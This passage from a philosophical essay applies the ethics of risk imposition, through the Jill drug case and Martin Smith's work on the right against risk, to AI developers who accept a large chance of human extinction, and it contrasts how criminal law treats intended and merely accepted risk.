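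People already judge risky choices without waiting for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug would safely relieve it without quite curing it. Of two others, one would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and she can't tell which is which. If she gave him one of those two and happened to cure him, she would still deserve blame. A developer who could look for medicines with a narrow, safe system, but chooses a general one with a 25% chance of killing everyone, resembles Jill giving her patient one of those two drugs.

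Some philosophers go further and think that putting people in danger wrongs them even if no harm follows. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many accept a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm, though attempts to define it run into well-known puzzles. If people have such a right, everyone alive can already complain about both developers, even though extinction would leave no one to complain.

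Before extinction happens, the strongest of these complaints is about the size of the risk, because people can still reduce it. Criminal law is better suited to prosecuting the person who intends extinction than the one who knowingly risks it. A 1% chance of intended extinction might support a charge of attempted murder, while a 25% chance that is merely accepted would support reckless endangerment at most. Yet stopping the person who accepts the 25% risk would prevent 25 times as many expected deaths.
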